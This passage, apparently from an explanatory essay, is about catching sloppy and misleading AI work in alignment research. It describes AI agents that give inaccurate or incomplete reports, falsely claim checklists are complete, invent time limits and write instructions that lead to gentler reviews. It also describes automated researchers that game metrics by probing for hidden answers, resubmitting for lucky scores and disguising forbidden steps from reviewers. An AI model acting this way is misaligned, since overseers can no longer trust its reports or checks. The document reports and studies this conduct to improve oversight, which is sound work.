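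Showing that a method is this reliable would take a very large experiment. If judges reviewed 50 flawed studies and caught every one, their true false-pass rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. To establish a rate below 0.2%, they would have to review about 1,500 flawed studies and catch them all. Few fields could supply that many studies already known to be flawed, so researchers would probably have to plant most of the errors themselves, and planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

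## How slop is detected and reduced in practice

Debate and trained critics are still mostly research projects, but people who use AI agents need ways to catch slop now. The easiest is to ask the agent a single question about its work. They can also have a second AI review the work, run it themselves, or plant errors to test their reviewers.

### Asking the agent

When Greenblatt's agents had left things out, they usually admitted it if he asked, "did you complete the full instructions?" The question takes a few seconds to ask and catches omissions that the agent's report glosses over.

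These admissions suggest that the agents were not trying to keep up a lie, and Greenblatt has not seen an Anthropic model tell a clear, obviously intentional lie. The admissions may also mean that the model knew about the gaps when it wrote its report, but the question may have made it compare its work with the instructions for the first time.

An honest agent that believes a faulty proof will still say that the proof is complete. The answer also depends on how the question is worded. Asking whether the refactoring had happened revealed that parts of the async code were missing, while asking how the code worked did not. Greenblatt also found that an agent sometimes takes a request to look for issues as a hint that there is one. One agent kept asking him where the issue was when none existed.

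An agent's answers also become less reliable when it has to give a particular answer before it can stop. Greenblatt wrote a checklist for his agents, and a program that kept them running until they printed a sentence saying they had finished the task and the whole checklist. Sometimes they printed it when it was false. They also fixed some of the problems on the list and skipped the rest, or cited time limits that did not exist. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the agent wasted time on it, but without one the agent often skipped parts of the task. Greenblatt settled on a shorter checklist and had other agents do separate checks.

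### A second AI as reviewer

A fresh copy of the model assesses fairly simple work reasonably well when told to be critical and not to trust the existing write-up. Greenblatt found four weaknesses in this method on harder work.

If the working agent starts the reviewer itself, it sometimes writes instructions that lead to a much gentler review. Users can avoid this by writing the instructions themselves. Reading the agent's write-up can also convince a reviewer that the agent achieved something it didn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for exactly that kind of cheating. Reviewers' assessments can have surprisingly little to do with real progress, because an agent that cheats gets less done but has more impressive results. If several agents attempt a task and a reviewer picks the best attempt, it may well pick the one that cheated. Reviewers are much more likely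 to miss cheating if nobody tells them to look for it and what kind to expect. Users can easily do this for familiar tricks, but they can't describe tricks they don't know about.

When a reviewer points out that something is missing, the agent may call the omission a documented limitation or future work, and AI reviewers often accept this. Even a hint from a human user has more effect than an AI reviewer's objection, so a person who reads the review and follows up on two or three points may achieve more than another round of AI review.

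A controlled experiment also shows that instructions affect AI peer review. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Three models reviewed the astrophysics papers twice, once with a one-sentence request for a referee's report and once with 978 lines of instructions.

| Model | Planted errors found with one sentence | Planted errors found with detailed instructions |
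|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

The instructions helped Claude and Gemini a great deal and GPT-5.5 hardly at all. But the choice of model made the biggest difference. With the short request, GPT-5.5 found five times as many errors as Gemini.

An AI reviewer can also detect a problem without reporting it. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers with one planted error each, in which the best AI reviewer caught 27% of the errors. Some of the errors missing from its final review were in its working notes.

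*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng et al., 2025) found the same problem with fabricated research. An AI wrote papers about experiments that nobody had run, and three OpenAI models scored them as conference reviewers would. In the most successful group of papers, 82% passed at a lenient threshold and 67% passed at a stricter one, meant to match a real conference that accepts about 32% of submissions. Reviewers that raised concerns about a paper's integrity often gave it an accepting score anyway.

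Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to check explicitly for fabrication. In a test that mixed real and fabricated papers, the share with at least one integrity warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. They recommend that a paper with a warning should not pass unless a senior reviewer overrides the warning. That would make warnings affect the decision, but it would create a lot of work, because o3, the best of the three models at this task, also flagged 45% of the real papers. These models are old now, and they saw only the text and could not run code.

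Greenblatt noticed that reviewers judged a project less well if its agents had already been running periodic reviews and acting on them. Where the problems were worst, he tailored prompts and checks to the specific issue. This solved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of another, but it slowed the work and bloated the output.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

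A model grading answers will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. The judges in the study therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. This is a problem for using a weaker, trusted model to review a stronger one.

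Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much a panel of AI judges is worth when its errors are correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average verdict is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Their main panel had ten judges and a correlation of 0.206, which makes it worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right at least 91% of the time on one set of questions. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only about 1.4.

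Variety helps, but it can reduce accuracy. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. Using a different kind of AI judge may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the errors of language models and of specialised "decision models" were correlated. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the panel on a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes its members share, but alignment researchers have few such examples for the judgements that matter most.

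Shared errors do less harm when reviewers look for flaws instead of voting, because only one reviewer has to find each flaw. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all 11 together caught 93. Rerunning the same model did not turn up more errors, so the gain came from using different models.

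If the 11 reviewers had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and they would almost certainly have caught all 100. They missed seven, all of them omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no reviewer asked about it. Greenblatt's agents were also most inclined to hide omissions.

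### Checking the work instead of the report

Running the whole program would have exposed the failed async refactoring, regardless of the summary. Users may have to run such end-to-end tests themselves, because Greenblatt's agents were very reluctant to run them and did a poor job even when he asked. They preferred narrow tests of individual functions, which they could be confident of passing. He guesses that this is because failed tests led to low scores in training. End-to-end tests miss problems in any part of the program they don't use, and they can take a lot of setup if the program depends on other systems.

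For an experiment, the closest equivalent is independent replication, in which someone repeats the experiment from a description of the method. They don't use the original code, which might contain a bug, or the original write-up, which might be persuasive. Replication catches coding errors and lucky results, but it can take as much work as the original experiment and does not catch flaws in the design. For example, if the answers to an honesty test are all in an encyclopedia, the test may measure knowledge instead of honesty, and a replication would repeat that mistake.

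Checking automatically that cited works exist takes much less effort, and Ansari (2026) proposes that conferences do this in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*. Ansari analysed 100 made-up citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, even though three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

Such a check would miss a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. In the astrophysics papers that Zubeldia and colleagues used, most AI reviewers caught few of the planted citation errors, and no ordinary reviewer caught more than 27%. Their own system, Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 47%. Retrieval gave no clear advantage in machine learning, whose literature the models seemed to know better. Claude also found more of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers when it could run code (91% instead of 79%), but the size of this gain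 is uncertain because there were only 15 papers.

An AI reviewer's findings need checking as well. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a model that searched for 450 corruptions planted in 150 papers. It found 50% when it received one paper at a time and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large batches. It invented findings, including a "quantum-powered toaster" that appeared in none of the papers, instead of reporting that it had not got through all of them. A simple program that searches the paper for each quoted passage would expose inventions like this with very little compute.

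### Planting errors to test a reviewer

A developer can estimate a reviewer's false-pass rate by adding known flaws to work that seems sound and counting how many the reviewer misses. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), "performs comparably to prior methods" becomes "consistently surpasses all prior methods", which the results do not support. The reviewer should also get unaltered copies, without knowing which are which, so that the developer can count false alarms.

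Litvak's best reviewer missed 29 of 100 planted errors, so the estimated false-pass rate for a paper with one error of this kind is 29%. The 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 39%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the errors were spread over only ten papers.

The more errors a paper has, the more likely a reviewer is to catch at least one, but the less likely they are to catch them all. Suppose a paper has two errors and the reviewer has an independent 71% chance of catching each. The reviewer would miss both about 8% of the time (0.29²) and catch both about 50% of the time (0.71²), so about half of such papers would still contain an error after their authors fixed everything the reviewer found.

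These figures mean little without the rate of false alarms, since a reviewer that objected to everything would never pass bad work. Litvak's best reviewer made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues also used unaltered copies and found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems.

Reviewing a paper with GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 in Litvak's test, while Refine.ink, a commercial service, cost about $50 and caught 57 errors, including some that the other systems missed. Making good test errors takes more work than running the reviews. Litvak's first errors were so easy that the models found nearly all of them, and he made harder ones partly by deleting text.

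Researchers can also use planted errors to estimate how many genuine errors remain. Suppose a reviewer catches 71% of the planted errors and also finds five genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about seven (5 / 0.71) and two remain. But if the reviewer catches only 10% of genuine errors, there were about 50 and 45 remain. Litvak suggests applying this correction separately to each type of error, but points out that it fails for types that no system can catch, since a reviewer will find none of them however many there are.

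### Freezing the method before the results

An agent that can try many versions of an analysis will eventually find one that looks good. If a treatment has no effect and someone tests it in 20 independent ways, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A reader who sees only the significant result will take it as evidence that the treatment works. Developers can guard against this by requiring a dated description of the method, including what would count as failure, before anyone sees the results. Anthropic used frozen method descriptions in its work with automated researchers.

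Zubeldia and colleagues evaluated a version of Skepthical frozen on 21 April 2026. They took their astrophysics papers from the next day's submissions, so they could not have tuned the system to do well on those papers. The evaluation could still be biased in other ways, since the same team designed both the benchmark and the system.

Registering a prediction in advance also makes its failure visible. Hossain and colleagues registered the prediction that judges from the same model family, or with the same style of prompt, would make more similar errors. One dataset supported neither part of the prediction, while another supported the part about model families. Without the registration, they could easily have reported only the second dataset.

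Freezing the description takes little effort, but it does not improve a bad method, and it works only if someone compares the finished work with the description. Greenblatt found that agents often relax the constraints of a hard task and do not always say so. An agent that can edit the frozen description could relax its constraints too, so the developer should keep a copy that the agent cannot edit. Researchers also have good reasons to change course during exploratory work, and a strict freeze would hinder them. Dated amendments allow changes and record them.

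### Measuring slop in text

Shaib and colleagues tried several ways of automatically scoring text for slop, using the articles and answers that their editors had marked up. The editors had barely agreed in their overall verdicts, but they agreed more on some specific faults. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.75 on whether a text had factual problems, 0.55 on whether it had too little content for its length, and only 0.24 on problems of tone.

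The faults that led editors to call a text slop depended on what the text was for. Factual errors and poor structure best predicted the label in short answers to search questions, while irrelevant material, padding and tone mattered more in news articles.

Software did poorly at reproducing these verdicts. The most successful method used only grammatical features, such as how deeply phrases are nested inside one another. Given one text the editors had called slop and one they had not, it would pick out the slop about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini did no better than chance at agreeing with the editors, despite having their full guide. GPT-5 called only 8% of the texts slop, while people called about 35% of them slop. When it looked for one type of fault at a time, GPT-5 found faults in about as many articles as the editors did, but mostly in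 different passages.

The editors' marks covered both style and substance, but the method that worked best detects only style. It costs almost nothing to run and might help a website filter out junk. It would be of little use to an alignment team, because it could flag a correct proof written in clumsy prose and pass a well-written plan with a fatal assumption.

### Preventing slop

All these checks look for bad work after a model has produced it. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski proposes making models more coherent so that they produce less of it. A coherent model would apply its knowledge in every context where it matters, instead of stating a fact in one conversation and contradicting it in the next. Its understanding of human values would affect the code it writes as well as its discussions of ethics. It would accept the conclusion an argument supports, even if the user had asked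 for a different one. Demski's false proofs instead reach the requested conclusion through invalid arguments.

A coherent model would also track the limits of its knowledge. Demski thinks current language models have no natural way to do this, because they produce only probabilities for the next piece of text. Those probabilities can be spread over many options because the model lacks the answer, or because there are many good ways to phrase an answer it has, and they do not distinguish the two cases.

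Researchers call a model's ability to assess its own thinking metacognition, and one test of it is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the statements it gives an 80% probability are true. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, of which 70 are correct. It gives 50 of them a 96% chance of being correct, and 48 are. It gives the other 50 a 44% chance, and 22 are. Someone who accepts only the first group gets 4% bad proofs instead of 30%, and can spend the remaining time checking the second group. A model that gave every proof a 70% chance would also be well calibrated, but its estimates would not help anyone choose between the proofs.

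Calibration is hard to verify where it would help most, such as on claims about a future AI system. Researchers can compare a model's confidence with the truth on solved problems, but good calibration there may not carry over. Graders can also train a model not to express uncertainty. Better metacognition might therefore reduce slop more in programming, where tests expose overconfidence, than in conversation.

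Demski suggests logical induction as a starting point for coherent reasoning. Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It guarantees that no feasible betting strategy can win unlimited money against those probabilities while risking only a limited amount. He thinks ideas from it could plausibly improve modern AI, but the essay does not say how to build them into a language model.

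The main objection is that such improvements would speed up dangerous AI just as much. One commenter argued that the main obstacle to superintelligence is that models can't yet form coherent and correct ideas about any complex subject, which is roughly the ability Demski wants them to have. Another participant, defending Demski, imagined an advance that brought abilities useful for safety forward by three days and dangerous ones by one, which would give safety researchers two extra days to use the better AI. The first commenter thought the ratio was one to one, in which case researchers would gain no time and superintelligence would arrive a day sooner.

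In reply, a participant compared AI abilities to a landscape with cliffs, because a model can do very well on tasks that people can test and then fail suddenly on slightly harder ones. People who see only the good results will trust it on the harder tasks too. The participant argued that better reasoning would make performance fall more gradually, which could make AI safer as well as more powerful. The commenter answered that capabilities researchers will have to solve this problem anyway to reach superintelligence, so safety researchers gain nothing by solving it early unless something else then delays superintelligence. A shortage of computing power might cause such a delay, but the commenter doubts it.

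Greenblatt is also wary of helping AI companies become more successful, since he thinks faster progress is generally bad. He suggests that safety researchers leave sloppiness in ordinary software engineering to the companies, which have commercial reasons to fix it, and focus on making AIs useful for conceptual research that is very hard to check. He also likes the idea of pushing companies to shift some effort from raw capability to reducing sloppiness.

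## Does skill on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones?

Wentworth predicts that the same AIs will make real discoveries in physics and produce slop in alignment. A reader thought such discoveries would prove the AIs capable of more than slop. Wentworth answered that hard-to-verify problems differ systematically from easy-to-verify ones, so nobody should be very surprised if an AI does well on one kind and fails on the other. He also argued that training on hard-to-verify problems rewards AIs for appealing to the graders' biases.

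The first argument makes failure plausible but doesn't help estimate how much skill would carry over. The second applies only if developers train on hard-to-check work with flawed graders. They could instead train on tasks with checkable answers and hope that the skill carries over to hard-to-check work.

### Training on a stand-in task

Bowkis and colleagues call this approach generalisation. The developer has a true task that is hard to check, such as designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The developer trains the AI on a related task that is easier to check, which they call a training proxy. Here the proxy might be predicting the results of past honesty tests. An AI that learns to predict those results may learn a lot about what makes models behave as they do, which could help it design a better test.

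But the proxy is only as good as the existing tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tests are right about 80 out of 100 models. An AI that predicts every test result scores 100% on the proxy, but a developer who treats its predictions as verdicts on honesty will be wrong about 20 models, and more training on the proxy can't correct those errors.

A more basic difficulty is that checking whether the skill carried over requires measuring how well the AI does the true task, and the developer used a proxy because nobody could measure that reliably. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict when a skill will carry over, which would resemble Carlsmith's idea of trusting an output because of the process behind it. The other is to get better at judging the true task, for example through debate. A developer who could do that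 might train on the true task directly, though it could still take fewer resources to train on the proxy and use the better method of judging only to check the result.

In a looser version of the plan, developers train models on more and more tasks, most of them checkable, without choosing a particular proxy, and expect general competence to follow. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for this suggestion. People can judge ordinary writing, so developers can train models on it directly. Bowkis and colleagues think this explains models' good writing better than skill carried over from mathematics does, which makes the good writing weaker evidence that general competence will follow.

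### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment team studied a closely related problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They asked whether a strong model can learn to do better than a weak teacher that makes mistakes. The weak teacher stood in for people, and the strong student for a future AI that people cannot fully supervise.

The researchers first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called the share of the gap that the student closed the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

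PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student it trains gets 72%, and the copy trained on correct answers gets 80%. The PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.6. A student that gave the same answers as its teacher would also get 60%, for a PGR of 0.

One reason to expect a PGR above 0 is that a large model has already learned a lot from its initial training on text, so the teacher may only have to show it which task to do. For instance, a model that can write complicated code has probably also learned to recognize, to some degree, whether the code does what the user asked.

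Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 student typically recovered about half of the gap between itself and a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a much older model. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of some small gaps, but almost none of the gap when they had the weakest teachers. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. This is the least encouraging result for alignment, because developers build many of their graders by training them to predict people's judgements.

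Students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the errors. Stopping at the best moment would have helped, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers even when the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, though it did not help on every task. A follow-up by EleutherAI, an AI research group, compared modifications to the training method and found possible signs of consistent improvement from only one, a version of this confidence method.

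The experiment may make the problem look easier than it is. The student models had learned from text by people who could already do these tasks well, but there is no text by a superhuman alignment researcher to learn from. A future model will also have learned a great deal about people, so it may imitate their mistakes more easily than the students imitated a small model's.

The proposal to train only on checkable work is closer to a variant called easy-to-hard generalisation, in which the teacher labels the easy examples reliably and leaves the hard ones unlabelled. The student then has no wrong answers to copy, but it also gets no labelled examples of the hard tasks, which matter most.

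### Automated researchers and the PGR

Because the PGR is a single number, an AI agent can try to raise it without anyone judging its ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in which nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find better ways for a weak model with half a billion parameters to train one with 4 billion. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results on a forum.

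The main task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days (800 hours of combined agent time), at a cost of about $18,000. With the invented numbers above, a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4% accuracy, just below the ceiling of 80%.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. A fairer check is to apply the methods to tasks the agents had not been trying to improve on. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, the latter still about twice the score of the human-tuned methods. The second method tested scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the results on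 code worse.

The researchers also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems. The method, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, estimates which of the weak teacher's labels are wrong and corrects them. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't extract enough information from the larger model for the corrections to work, but they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data used to develop them.

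The agents gamed the metric in several ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the strong model pick that answer without using the teacher at all.
- On the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests to find out which were correct. They also worked out which programs came from the same model, and which models were more often right.
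- Some trained with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result, and built the next round on it.
- Agents found hidden answers by changing a single prediction, submitting again and checking whether the score rose. They used this on the five examples they were least sure about.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But some of the tricks also worked on the separate, harder test questions in mathematics and coding, because those questions had the same patterns. So success on new questions doesn't prove that a method is a real solution.

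The agents' development also suggests that they relied heavily on feedback. When the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, the agents made much less progress. Many of these ideas sounded principled but did not work. Agents that chose their own ideas as they went could drop such an idea after a bad early result. On a hard-to-check task, they may never see a bad result and could keep pursuing the idea.

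Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train agents for fuzzier work, such as deciding the scope of a research project. But calculating the performance gap recovered (PGR) for a task requires knowing the correct answers, since both the student's score and the ceiling depend on them. Without those answers, developers would have to trust that a method that had worked on several checkable tasks would also work on an uncheckable one.

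### Ten measurable alignment failures

In an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested automated researchers on problems closer to everyday alignment work. They built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and had them find ways to train undesirable behaviour out of small open models. Teams of five agents worked on one of ten behaviours at a time for up to 48 hours. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor and could not involve copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

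For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve a model's results on three to five benchmarks. A method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed on each benchmark. A method therefore couldn't score well by improving some benchmark results and ignoring another. For example, closing 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 0% on a third gives an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0. A method also failed if it significantly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

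| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the winning method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group drive what it writes | 60% |
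| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The three behaviours at the bottom of the table are also among the most likely to produce slop. But the target models and benchmarks differed from row to row, so this could be a coincidence.

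The researchers hid one further benchmark for each behaviour from the agents. On all ten of these hidden benchmarks, the method that led the agents' rankings beat the untrained model. The researchers then took the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and applied it to other models, 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvement persisted. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, these methods helped with almost every failure. But when the agents had only a single benchmark to improve, the results did not generalise. Researchers therefore seem to need several different measures of a behaviour, and for some properties of a future system they may not have even one good measure.

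For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas, which the study team implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

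The comparison favours the agents in two ways, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs after every result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scores, some of which were high by chance. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. With four methods, it would be about 3 points too high. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can supply promising methods in large numbers for people to refine, and they don't treat the result as a direct contest.

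Some agents deliberately tried to profit from luck. Monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of the 39 the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Other agents made training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a forbidden step so that the reviewer would miss it. None of the winning methods came from a confirmed cheat. But another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision in each suspected case, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that the agents also failed to recognise.

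The agents also used very similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the target model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one earlier paper. On power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer some answers over others. Benchmarks could show whether these methods worked. But if the agents had agreed this closely about what an experiment implied, their agreement would have been weak evidence that they were right.

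In another test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt had closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This resembles the plan of using each generation to align the next. But the researchers judged the result by the same measure Sonnet 5 had been working to improve, and the test covered only those ten failures.

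The study does not contradict Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated research is dangerous when flawed human judgement lets errors through. Partly because of that argument, Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures, so that they could use benchmarks instead of fallible human judgement to determine what worked. The other reasons were that public benchmarks already existed and that human researchers' time was holding up progress. Some fallible judgement remained, because some of the benchmarks used a language model to grade answers.

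Success on a hidden benchmark shows that a training method carries over from one measure of sycophancy to another, but Wentworth's claim is about whether the researcher's skill carries over from work that someone can score to work that nobody can. Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving open-ended research questions to agents running the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the experts rejected both papers. Two papers are too few to settle the question, but the rejections fit Wentworth's prediction better than the benchmark scores alone would suggest.

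### When nothing can score the work

Greenblatt's experience also fits that prediction. In his essay for Redwood Research, he writes that models "seem to barely try at all" on very hard-to-check tasks, especially conceptual work and writing that no program can grade. He often feels that they are bluffing. He distinguishes this behavior from apparent-success-seeking and expects the two to have partly separate causes. He also thinks models' ability to make work seem good is improving faster than their ability to do good work, especially where checking is hard.

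Greenblatt thinks the lack of effort is a failure to bring out abilities the models already have. If he is right, skill may carry over to conceptual work but go unused, and a weak teacher might be able to bring it out, as the teachers in the 2023 experiments sometimes did. If the models lack the ability, better supervision of this kind won't supply it. Telling these explanations apart would require training or instructions that improve the conceptual work, and a reliable way to recognise the improvement.

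The models Greenblatt used are older than the one in the August study. He believes this problem harms safety research more than capabilities research, because safety research involves more of the conceptual tasks on which the models don't try.

### From mathematics to conversation

In *Where and What to Reward?* (May 2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to measure how far training carries over from mathematics to open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies got mathematics problems or questions from many academic fields, and a program or small model checked their final answers. Others got ordinary chat requests, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored their replies.

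| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many fields, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training improved conversation, producing 45% of the gain from chat training on one chat benchmark and 71% on the other. Chat training improved mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematics training did, although the model never saw a correct answer.

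But more training on checkable tasks did not close the remaining gap. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions with checked answers, scored 30.3 and 65.0 on the two chat benchmarks, about the same as the model trained only on mathematics. This is evidence that a wider range of checkable tasks will not be enough, at least for small models. Some of the initial gain may also have come from teaching a model with no assistant training to give a proper answer.

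AI judges assigned the chat scores, so the scores measure approval, and a model trained on human preferences may have learned to win approval without giving better answers. Yin and colleagues found that most of the advantage on Arena-Hard remained when they adjusted for length and formatting, but that adjustment wouldn't account for subtler ways of sounding right. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that standard AI judges systematically underrate expert human writing compared with fluent model prose. Researchers who rely on such judges could mistake a gain in fluency for a gain in skill.

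Conversation is also an easy case, because most people can tell whether an answer to an everyday question is helpful. The chat-trained model did better because developers had a reward model that captured these judgements reasonably well. They have no comparable reward model for judging what an experiment implies about a much stronger successor, so they would have to rely on the smaller gains that carry over from checkable tasks, or on a grader they have less reason to trust.

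Within programming, skills seem to carry over more readily. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training a version of Kimi, an open model, on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks raised its scores on all six benchmarks tested, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On one set of 20 long tasks, the number solved rose from one to five. On the tasks that only the trained model solved, the original model had typically forgotten requirements, tested too narrowly, broken working code without noticing, or checked its work against weak evidence. Greenblatt complained of similar habits in his agents, so training on checkable tasks may fix some of the sloppiness he saw. However, all six benchmarks score the work, so they can't show whether the better habits persist on tasks that have no way of being scored.

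Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research to compare training proxies, as well as to test oversight methods. Experimenters would train models on different proxies and test them on problems that people solved after the models' training data ended. Weaker models with older training data would allow more of these tests, because more results have appeared since. The tests would measure how much skill carried over from each proxy to judgements that were hard when the original researchers made them.

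## Would errors in alignment research be found in time?

Scientists have often shared mistaken beliefs, and science has progressed anyway because later experiments exposed many of the errors. Physicists eventually gave up the luminiferous aether, partly because Michelson and Morley found no sign that the Earth's motion through it affected the measured speed of light. The mistake wasted a lot of effort but did no lasting harm, and nobody had needed to get the answer right the first time.

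Bowkis and colleagues point out that this kind of correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where results are hard to confirm with confidence. A field can also become less reliable over time. They write that alignment research could be mostly right or mostly wrong at any given moment, and researchers might be unable to tell which.

In alignment, the decisive experiment may also be too dangerous to run. To find out whether a powerful AI system would do serious harm if it had the chance, a developer would have to give it the chance, and an unsafe system would then do the harm. Developers can instead test weaker systems, or test the powerful one where it can do little damage, but then someone has to judge what the results imply about real use.

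### Fast and slow feedback

Developers get much better feedback on capabilities research than on alignment research. Demski argues in the comments on *Anti-Slop Interventions?* that developers soon discard an AI's suggested improvements if they visibly fail, so the ones to worry about are those that appear to work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI proposes 100 changes to the way a developer trains its models. The developer tests them all and within days drops the 90 that don't help. Three of the remaining ten also make later models more willing to deceive people, but the quick tests can't distinguish them from the other seven, and nobody will notice the problem for two model generations. The developer builds all three into the next model, which is more capable.

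Demski thinks it is closer to the truth to distinguish between short-term and long-term effects than to say that AI will be good at capabilities research and bad at alignment research. An AI could become good at alignment work that gets fast feedback, such as the work on ten measurable failures that Anthropic gave to its automated researchers. Some capabilities research gets slow feedback, but a developer whose long-term plan for a stronger model fails can usually try another.

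### A chain of safety assessments

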